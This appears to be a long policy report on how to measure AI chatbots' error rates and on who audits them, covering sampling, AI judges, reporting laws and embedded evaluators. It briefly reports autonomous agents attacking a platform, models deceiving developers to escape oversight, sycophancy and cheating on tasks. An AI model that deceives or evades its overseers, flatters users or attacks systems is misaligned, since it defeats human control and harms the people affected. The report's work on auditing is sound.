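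An auditor could learn from this entry that scribes invent and omit content, and look for those faults in real notes. But the entry doesn't give the number of notes the scribes wrote, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Dividing the number of entries by an estimate of total use wouldn't give the error rate either, because journalists cover only a few errors and tend to choose dramatic ones.

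The labels also need checking. The OECD's AI-generated explanation treats the audit as evidence of "realized harm", or at least indirect harm, but the auditor general counted invented and missing content in simulated consultations with no real patients.

### Getting help from users

Many chatbots let people download their own history, so users can give researchers conversations that an operator won't share. A research team can ask users to donate their conversations. After removing identifying details, the team can have experts check a random sample of the answers. Donated conversations include the follow-up questions, omissions and misunderstandings that scripted audits lack.

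However, donors may not be typical users. People who have asked a chatbot about an illness or a debt, where a wrong answer could do a lot of damage, may not want to share the conversation. Suppose 30% of the people invited agree to donate, and 5% of the answers they received were wrong. If the error rate for the other 70% was 10%, the overall rate would be 8.5%, but collecting more conversations from willing donors would still give an estimate of about 5%. WildChat, the collection that Potts and Sudhof used, has this problem because its users chose to take part. Researchers can adjust only for differences they can observe, such as the user's age or the conversation's topic.

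Experts may also be unable to tell from a conversation whether the answer was right. A chatbot's advice about a tax credit could be correct for one person and wrong for another with a different income. Donors can sometimes supply the missing information. For example, a doctor and patient could agree to record a visit so that an expert could compare the AI scribe's note with the recording.

In organised user testing, researchers recruit people, give them tasks with known answers, and record what they conclude, as Bean and colleagues did in their medical experiment. Such tests can show whether people end up with the right answer, which even a complete set of chat logs often can't. Researchers can also plant errors and count how many the participants catch, to estimate what share of errors users notice.

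In these tests, unlike in donated conversations, the experts know the right answer, but the problem is imaginary, so participants may take less care than they would with their own money or health. If participants bring real problems instead, researchers have to find out the right answer afterwards, which is often impossible. In Google's SymptomAI study, fewer than one in ten participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis.

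### Sampling the operator's records

An auditor with access to all of a system's outputs can draw a random sample of them. Such access usually requires the operator's permission or a legal right. In one example, auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to the IRS for TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (June 2026). IRS employees handled these calls, but an auditor could use the same method on a chatbot's logs.

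The auditors randomly selected 100 calls from each of two IRS departments, out of about 3.8 million recordings from February to May 2025, and judged them against taxpayers' rights and the agency's own rules. They found poor service in 52 of the 200 calls, or 26%, with a margin of error of about 6 points by the simple formula. Most of the problems were dropped calls, failed transfers and long holds. Staff gave inaccurate information in only 14 calls, or 7%, so the 26% is not an error rate for their answers.

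The 26% also needs adjusting, because the sample wasn't in proportion to the calls. One department, Accounts Management, received 63% of the calls but supplied only half of the sample. It had 34 poor calls out of 100, against 18 for the other department. Weighting the two results by the number of calls gives:

0.63 × 34% + 0.37 × 18% ≈ 28%

TIGTA's 95% ranges are wider than the simple formula gives, at about 8–37% for one department and 21–48% for Accounts Management. Together they imply a margin of roughly 10 points on the 28%. The 6-point margin mentioned in the audit was a planning target based on an expected problem rate of 10% of calls. Even the low end of the combined range, about 18%, is well above that rate.

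The sample included dropped calls, which the IRS didn't systematically record. Managers had told TIGTA that they couldn't develop a system to track them because it is hard to determine where a dropped call originates. The auditors could count them by listening. But they could sample only recorded calls, so their results don't cover people who never got through. IRS staff answered about 28 million of 68 million call attempts in fiscal year 2025.

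An auditor of a chatbot would face similar limits, because the sample can't include conversations that the operator didn't save or has deleted. The IRS, for example, keeps its call recordings for only 60 days. The auditor, not the operator, should draw the sample, and should see enough of the user's records to judge the answer. With this access, TIGTA could have estimated how often the IRS chatbot fails real taxpayers, which it could not do by testing 53 search terms.

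Auditors can oversample suspicious outputs if they weight the results to correct for it. Suppose a keyword filter marks 2% of a chatbot's answers as risky. Experts check 500 of these and find that 60% are wrong, then check 500 of the remaining answers and find that 3% are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 4.1%. The raw share of wrong answers among the 1,000 checked, 31.5%, would far overstate it. This approach gives the auditor 315 wrong answers to study, while a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 41.

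### Privacy and tests on live traffic

If privacy prevents an operator from sharing its logs, auditors can work on its premises and leave with only the grades they assigned. An operator can also use software to analyse the logs. Anthropic's tool Clio uses Claude to summarise conversations without identifying details, groups similar ones together, and shows analysts descriptions of the groups. It leaves out groups that are too small to protect the privacy of the people in them.

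Such a tool can show what people use a chatbot for and where they often seem dissatisfied, which would help an auditor decide what to sample. It is less suitable for counting errors. A summary of a conversation about tax deadlines may omit the date the chatbot got wrong, and a rare error may not appear because too few people encountered it. An outsider also has to trust the operator to run the tool on all the relevant logs and pass on the results.

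With more cooperation from the operator, auditors can measure how an update changes the error rate. The operator runs an A/B test, and experts grade a random sample of answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. Expert grades avoid the bias in users' ratings, but the experts would need to grade about 8,100 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6%.

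The operator could reduce this number by sending the same requests to both versions and showing users only one answer to each. If one version is right and the other wrong on 3% of requests, about 2,300 pairs of answers would be enough. The experts couldn't learn how users would have reacted to the hidden answers, though. The method also works poorly for long conversations, because what a user writes next depends on the reply they saw.

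### Correcting for an imperfect AI judge

Auditors can have an AI model grade far more outputs than experts could. The model will miss some errors and flag some correct outputs, but an auditor who knows how often it does each can correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it doesn't flag. The flagged rate combines real errors and false alarms:

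flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that the judge flags 12% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true rate is:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Out of 10,000 outputs, about 933 are wrong, and the judge flags 747 of these. It also flags 453 of the 9,067 correct ones, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms.

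To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, experts have to grade a random sample of the same system's outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Because most outputs are correct, a small mistake in the specificity can change the estimated error rate a great deal. If the experts' sample contains 456 correct outputs, an estimated specificity of 95% has a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The estimated error rate would be 6.8% if the true specificity were 93%, and 11.7% if it were 97%. At 88%, false alarms could account for every flag, and the estimated error rate would be zero.

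When errors are rare, a judge can miss all of them and still have high overall accuracy, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. In the election audit, de la Fuente and colleagues had analysts grade the answers to ordinary voter questions, but used a language model to classify 600 answers to leading questions based on disputed claims. Analysts reviewed 30 of these answers (5%) and judged the model 92–100% accurate. No chatbot endorsed the misleading claims in more than 4% of its English answers, so a judge that never recognised an endorsement could be at least 96% accurate on those answers.

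The correction can also stop working when the developer updates the system. Suppose the true error rate rises from 9.3% to 11%, but the new errors are more plausible, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. The judge then flags about 11% of outputs instead of 12%, and the system appears to have improved. Experts therefore need to grade a fresh sample after a major update. The correction requires an expert sample, which is missing for the failure rates from Potts and Sudhof's AI annotators.

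### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Sometimes an outsider has no random sample but does have two separate lists of errors. Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between the lists. Suppose that users reported 300 errors and auditors found 200 in the same period, with 6 on both lists. Users had reported 6 of the auditors' 200 errors, or 3%. If they reported 3% of all errors, the total is:

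300 ÷ 0.03 = 10,000

The usual form of the calculation is 300 × 200 ÷ 6, which gives the same answer. To turn this into an error rate, the outsider also needs to know how many outputs the system produced.

With an overlap of only 6, the estimate is very uncertain. Chance could easily produce an overlap of 3 or 12, which would change the estimated total to 20,000 or 5,000. The 95% range is roughly 4,600 to 27,000. Someone also has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error, and a single mistaken match would noticeably change the result.

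The method assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, users and auditors will both tend to find the obvious errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose that there are really 1,000 obvious errors and 17,000 subtle ones. Users report 150 of each kind, while auditors find 30 obvious errors and 170 subtle ones. The expected overlap is:

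(150 × 30 ÷ 1,000) + (150 × 170 ÷ 17,000) = 4.5 + 1.5 = 6

The outsider would again estimate 10,000 errors, although there are 18,000. The estimate can also be too high if the two groups look in different places. If most complaints come from Spanish speakers and the auditors check mainly English conversations, the lists will hardly overlap, even if together they contain most of the errors.

If the auditors found their 200 errors by checking a random sample of outputs, obvious and subtle errors were equally likely to be in it, and the bias largely disappears as long as the auditors recognise both kinds. But they could then calculate the error rate directly from the sample, without the users' list. Capture–recapture is more useful to an outsider who has, for example, a regulator's complaints and a newspaper's collection of cases. It can't give a precise total, but it can show that most errors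 are probably missing from both lists. In the example, the two lists contain 494 different errors, and even the low end of the 95% range is more than nine times that number.

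## Who has to report errors, and who is allowed to check?

An outsider who wants a random sample of a system's outputs needs the operator's consent or a legal right to it. Some laws also require companies to report certain failures to a regulator without being asked. As of December 2026, there are many such laws and agreements, but most concern deaths, crashes and catastrophes.

Suppose a chatbot gives people the wrong deadline for a tax return. Some of them file late and pay a small penalty. Nobody is injured, and few people trace the penalty back to the chatbot. An error like this is easy to verify and could affect thousands of people, so we should ask whether anyone outside the company would hear about it under each rule.

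### Monitoring without a standard

No US federal law requires private companies in general to count their chatbots' wrong answers. The most detailed official document on the subject is a report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST released in March 2026. It lists the problems that practitioners face, but imposes no duties and sets no standard.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for federal officials (33 attended), one for invited outside experts (26), and one for members of a NIST consortium (157). The report gives the total as over 250, although these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, and excerpts from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring and a longer list of obstacles. The table adds an invented example of each kind of monitoring for the tax chatbot.

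| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Checking a sample of its deadlines against the official ones |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Counting outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Finding out what users did after reading an answer |
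| Security | Can attackers or misusers exploit it? | Trying to extract another taxpayer's data |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Checking how long it keeps personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Estimating whether its errors fall mainly on poorer taxpayers |

Only the first and third kinds would be likely to reveal the wrong deadline. A company that records outages and attacks can truthfully say that it monitors its chatbot, even if it never checks an answer.

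Practitioners gave several reasons why checking answers is hard. One is that logs are often fragmented. The operator's website might store the taxpayer's question, while a search tool stores the page it retrieved and the developer's servers store the model's reply. An auditor who wants to know why the chatbot gave last year's deadline may have to match records from three companies. Another reason is the lack of known right answers, or ground truth. Tax deadlines are easy to look up, but nobody has a list of correct replies to every question about a complicated divorce.

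Even a company that has good records may not share them. The incentives to do so are weak, as described earlier, and participants pointed out that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Rao and colleagues add that logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' checks on their own compliance. Another complained that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events".

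The report doesn't measure how common these obstacles are, and the participants weren't a random sample of the industry. But they included developers, operators and outside evaluators, who should know what obstacles they face. They also disagreed about basic matters or left them open. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the unanswered questions.

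### What companies must report

Four sets of rules require companies to report some failures of AI systems to a public authority.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |
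| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| US medical-device reporting | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | Usually 30 days for manufacturers |
| US crash-reporting order | Certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some minor ones |

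None of these rules would require anyone to report the wrong tax deadline. Some could still expose everyday errors indirectly, and the EU's comes closest to doing so.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, its developer) to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including errors that hurt nobody. The provider keeps the results, but a national authority can demand documents and logs to check that the system complies with the act. An authority that decided to look could therefore find everyday errors.

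High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, credit or a job. A system like MiDAS, which Michigan used to accuse people of benefit fraud, would probably be high-risk. A chatbot that only explains tax rules probably wouldn't. If a high-risk system wrongly refused someone a benefit, the provider might have to report a serious incident, but only if the refusal had grave consequences or breached a fundamental right, for example through discrimination. A simple mistake about someone's income might not count as a serious incident.

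These duties also have little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but only when the harm is just as grave.

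Since August 2026, Article 85 of the AI Act has allowed anyone to complain to a national authority if they have grounds to believe that a company has broken the act, even if they weren't affected themselves. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't guarantee the person a remedy. A wrong answer doesn't in itself break the act, because the accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems. The taxpayer could complain that a chatbot had hidden that it was an AI, but not simply that it had given them the wrong date.

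California's SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions protect some AI staff, has a much higher threshold. It defines a critical safety incident as any of four things: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fatal medical advice from a chatbot to one person would probably not qualify, because the developer hadn't lost control of the model and one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

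Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more candidly, but outsiders won't be able to check whether a particular company reported a particular event.

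### Missed cancers and unnecessary braking

American medical-device rules have a lower threshold. One injury is enough, and a malfunction can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The rules apply to AI that the FDA regulates as a device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. That generally excludes general-purpose chatbots and software that only drafts a doctor's notes. If an American AI scribe recorded the wrong drug, as many of Ontario's did in tests, its developer would often have no duty to tell the FDA.

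Even for regulated devices, reports about individual patients are a poor way to detect a rising error rate. Suppose a program is specified to find 90% of cancers, and 1,000 of the patients whose scans it reads each year have cancer. It misses 100 of them. These misses may not count as malfunctions, because the FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Hospitals then install new scanners, and the program finds only 80% of cancers, missing 200. Each extra miss looks like the expected ones. To see that the rate has doubled, somebody has to count all the misses and know how many patients had cancer.

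The FDA publishes many of the reports it receives, and patients and doctors can submit their own. But the process starts only when somebody notices the harm and suspects the device. As the hospital audits showed, staff often miss this step, and hospitals don't always file required reports.

NHTSA, the road-safety regulator that fined Cruise over its crash report, has required reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its order, as amended in June 2025, covers crashes in which the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report a crash within five days if, for example, someone died, went to hospital or was hit while walking. For fully automated vehicles, they must also report less serious crashes each month if the damage probably exceeded $1,000. The order doesn't require companies to report errors such as a driverless car taking a wrong turn or blocking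 a junction unless there is a crash.

NHTSA publishes data from the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Companies have a commercial interest in this information, but without the version, an outsider can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update. A company would have to mention something like the dragging in the Cruise case in the written account.

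NHTSA has also learned of everyday errors through complaints, which it takes directly from drivers and publishes. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into Tesla cars that braked for no apparent reason, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The complaints didn't report any crashes, so the order wouldn't have required Tesla to report the events. The agency could see the pattern because drivers who didn't know one another had all complained to it. Wrong answers from chatbots are usually harder to notice than sudden braking, and no American agency keeps a comparable public file on them.

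### METR's staff at Anthropic

Some outsiders now have access that no law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic made a similar commitment. The scope of these programmes reflects the public fears about dangerous AI that they address.

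Anthropic's programme is the more open of the two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work at Anthropic with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

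Earlier reviewers had weaker rights. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report that Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and their conclusions didn't change during the company's checks.

The new terms led to a report with far more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

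The earlier arrangement wasn't necessarily better, because its reviewers had seen little that needed redacting, and evaluators with deeper access will see more secrets. METR is allowed to say when Anthropic has used its redaction rights and whether a finding depends on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

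Redaction should be less of a problem for an audit of user-facing errors. Publishing the share of tax questions that a chatbot gets wrong might embarrass its developer, but it wouldn't reveal to a competitor how to build a better model.

Such an audit wouldn't need a larger team either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment, which was about a different subject, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. If an expert needs five minutes to grade one chatbot answer, grading the 1,825 answers in the earlier sampling example would take about 152 hours, or four working weeks. Drawing the sample and protecting users' privacy would take extra time, but a team the size of METR's could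 plausibly do it.

### Who pays the evaluators

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

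Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that one contract is unlikely to make it dependent. But it has a partnership with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude, so a damaging finding could hurt its own sales. A nonprofit that refuses payment avoids this conflict, although it may still worry that the company will withdraw its access after a harsh report.

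### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company. The table shows what each will examine. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted and for publication to be delayed.

| Assessor | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports |
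| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | Own findings, within the agreed terms |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | One report, with nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

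According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". None of the four is assigned to sample ChatGPT's answers to the public and count the wrong ones.

Transluce's work comes closest. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review that begins in early December. Transluce staff can read transcripts from earlier training and testing, as well as the models' raw reasoning. They could discover that OpenAI lacks an adequate test for some harmful behaviour, as it did for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. That would help users indirectly. But a model can give the wrong tax deadline without deceiving or manipulating anyone, so even perfect tests for those behaviours wouldn't catch that error.

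The terms also leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a full version of the findings and can also hear disputes.

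Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six staff for four months. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, but its terms for conversations with OpenAI's employees are more restrictive. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

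A company has a fair reason to want this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But if an engineer told an assessor that OpenAI had stopped reading complaints about a certain kind of wrong answer, and there was no document to prove it, the public might learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who haven't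 been approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to admit them voluntarily, but agrees that their access falls short of the promise.

More access to employees would help an assessor find out whether a company ignores its users' complaints, but they would need more than that to measure an error rate. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An assessor who visits for six weeks can't see what happens to users after the next update. Independent monitoring would require someone to draw a new sample regularly, with a right to return that the company can't revoke after a bad result.

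### Auditors under the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The first auditors will therefore start work before those standards are due. Until then, each auditor and company may have to choose their own standards. Anthropic describes the pledge as working with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which is broad enough to cover very different kinds of work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord. If such assessors are enough, a company could keep its pledge without letting anyone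 check any of the answers it gave to the public.

The January standards could change this by requiring companies to sample live outputs or to show auditors how they handle complaints, but they may cover only security and catastrophic risks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's own preferences for outside assessors, which consist of four areas and seven principles. One principle is that companies should have time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. That makes sense for security flaws but, as explained earlier, not for most wrong answers.

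### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

Most people who find errors in AI systems aren't embedded assessors. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting system for them, modelled on how security researchers report software bugs. It would cover flaws in a broad sense, which Rao and colleagues describe as conditions in a system that lead to "undesirable effects or policy violations". This could include a chatbot repeatedly giving the wrong tax deadline.

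The proposal has three parts: a standard form for reports, company programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. The shared infrastructure matters because many products can have the same fault. Several operators may use one model, and several developers may have trained their models on the same outdated web page. A person who reports the fault to one operator has no practical way of finding the others affected.

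Under such a system, a report about the tax deadline might travel like this:

1. The finder fills in the form with the name and version of the chatbot, the date, the exact question, the answer, the correct deadline, and how often the error appeared when they repeated the question.
2. They send it to a coordination centre, which checks that the report is complete and works out who else might be affected.
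3. The centre passes it to the operator, the developer of the model, other operators that use the same model, and developers whose models may share the fault.
4. Each recipient tries to reproduce the error, fixes it if necessary, and tells the centre what it did.
5. The centre publishes the report, after a delay if immediate publication would help attackers.

An error reported this way would reach several outsiders. If a company told the finder that nobody else had the problem, as AECL told the Yakima hospital, the centre could contradict the company. But the system would still miss errors that nobody noticed.

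Nothing like this exists yet for AI as a whole. Incident databases accept reports, but each has its own criteria, and they don't pass every report on to every affected developer. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still noted the lack of a central reporting body. One of their workshop participants was unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security vulnerability.

### Protection for researchers

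A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules, such as avoiding harm to other users, protecting any private data they come across and reporting what they find. A legal safe harbour means the company won't sue them, and a technical one, which Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024, means it won't suspend their accounts for doing the research.

A proper audit of a chatbot might get a researcher into trouble, although asking it a few questions about tax is unlikely to. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have prohibited people from extracting ChatGPT's output automatically, which is how a researcher would collect 1,825 answers. Researchers can usually automate their questions through a developer interface instead, but the answers may differ from those in the consumer app.

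American law gives outside researchers only limited protection. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. Testing whether a chatbot's answers are accurate isn't clearly security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

Companies have reason to be cautious about a wider safe harbour, since someone trying to misuse a system could claim to be doing research. The rules of conduct are meant to address this, because anyone who broke them would lose the protection. Large numbers of worthless reports are harder to prevent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many poor reports written with AI. Staff would still have to read every report, but a standard form with steps to reproduce the error would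 help them reject bad ones faster.

Companies have adopted the security parts of the proposal much more readily than the rest. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe harbour template for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that adopt it. Anthropic has paid people to find general methods of getting past Claude's safeguards. When OpenAI's bug bounty opened in 2023, it excluded issues with the content of a model's answers unless there was also a security problem.

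Google made the same distinction when it launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It pays for faults such as an attack that makes an AI system leak someone's data. It asks researchers who find a problem with what the AI says to use the product's feedback button, so a report of the wrong tax deadline would go only to Google.

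## Does independent monitoring work, and what does it cost?

Google would be the only organisation able to count the wrong answers that people report through its feedback button. Independent monitoring means repeated checks by a body that neither the developer nor the operator controls. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator benefits when its recorded error rate is low.
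2. The operator decides what to count as an error, and it holds the logs.
3. Users often can't tell that an output is wrong, so their complaints won't correct the record.
4. Therefore, someone with access to the outputs and no stake in the result must sample them.

The first premise is true of the figures an operator publishes, but less clearly true of its internal figures, because an engineer who wants to fix a system benefits from a long list of its faults. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published unflattering accounts of their own mistakes, so companies can resist the incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives another reason for outside checks, which applies even when developers have good motives. Developers have a limited ability to anticipate the risks their systems create for others, and outsiders can question assumptions that everyone at the company shares.

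The second premise is mostly right, although an operator that holds the logs doesn't necessarily know what is in them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The evidence that operators control what outsiders see is clearer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

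The third premise depends most on the system. A programmer sees the code crash, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline may never find out that the answer was wrong. The case for outside sampling is therefore much stronger for systems whose users are unlikely to notice errors.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify. An operator could get an accurate error rate by drawing a random sample of its own outputs and paying experts to grade them blind. Outsiders couldn't confirm that rate, which is a reason to let them check the work but doesn't prove that they must do all of it. The premises also don't establish whether measuring errors reduces them.

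They also don't show how much access an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small classifiers, varying how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals when the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the internals was decisive when the auditor tried to catch a developer who had swapped in the model's response to a different input.

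Counting wrong answers is more like the first task, because both involve estimating an average from outputs. A chatbot auditor probably needs a good sample of real conversations more than access to the model's internal workings, as long as it can be sure the conversations are genuine. The simulations didn't test this on chatbots, though.

### The case for self-monitoring

People who favour self-monitoring argue that developers are better placed to do it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have complete documentation, can examine their systems directly and know which tools they have connected. An outsider who finds a wrong answer often can't tell whether the model, a search tool or a server caused it. For example, only Anthropic's engineers could have traced its 2025 compiler bug.

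Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update four days after starting the rollout, whereas Ontario's auditor general reported in 2026 on AI medical scribes that vendors submitted for testing in 2024. Self-monitoring doesn't require anyone outside the company to read private conversations. And a company that loses customers when quality falls already has a reason to find its errors.

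This argument is convincing when users can check the output and easily switch to a competitor. Programmers can usually do both. They noticed the faults in Claude Code and Codex and complained in public, and the companies investigated. Customer pressure worked there, although an outside monitor might have found some of the faults sooner, since one of Anthropic's lasted 42 days.

It works much less well if people can't spot errors or can't go elsewhere. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax can leave at any time, but has no reason to if the wrong answer sounds right. A benefit claimant who spots an error can't take the claim to another government. Patients usually can't check a program's output or choose which program their hospital uses. Many of the people whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud didn't know about the accusation until the state took their money.

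In such cases the developer's customer is the hospital or agency, not the person who suffers from the error. A hospital might be satisfied with software that saves its staff time, and it can't punish a developer for errors it doesn't know about.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a statistical model that scores each patient's risk of developing it. The model is not generative AI. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

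In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

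The program raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 843 of the alerts, about one in eight, were for patients who had sepsis. The program was still of some use, because it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis and who least needed an alert. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, which found that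 the program ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole stay were counted, but only 62% of the time when the count was limited to predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

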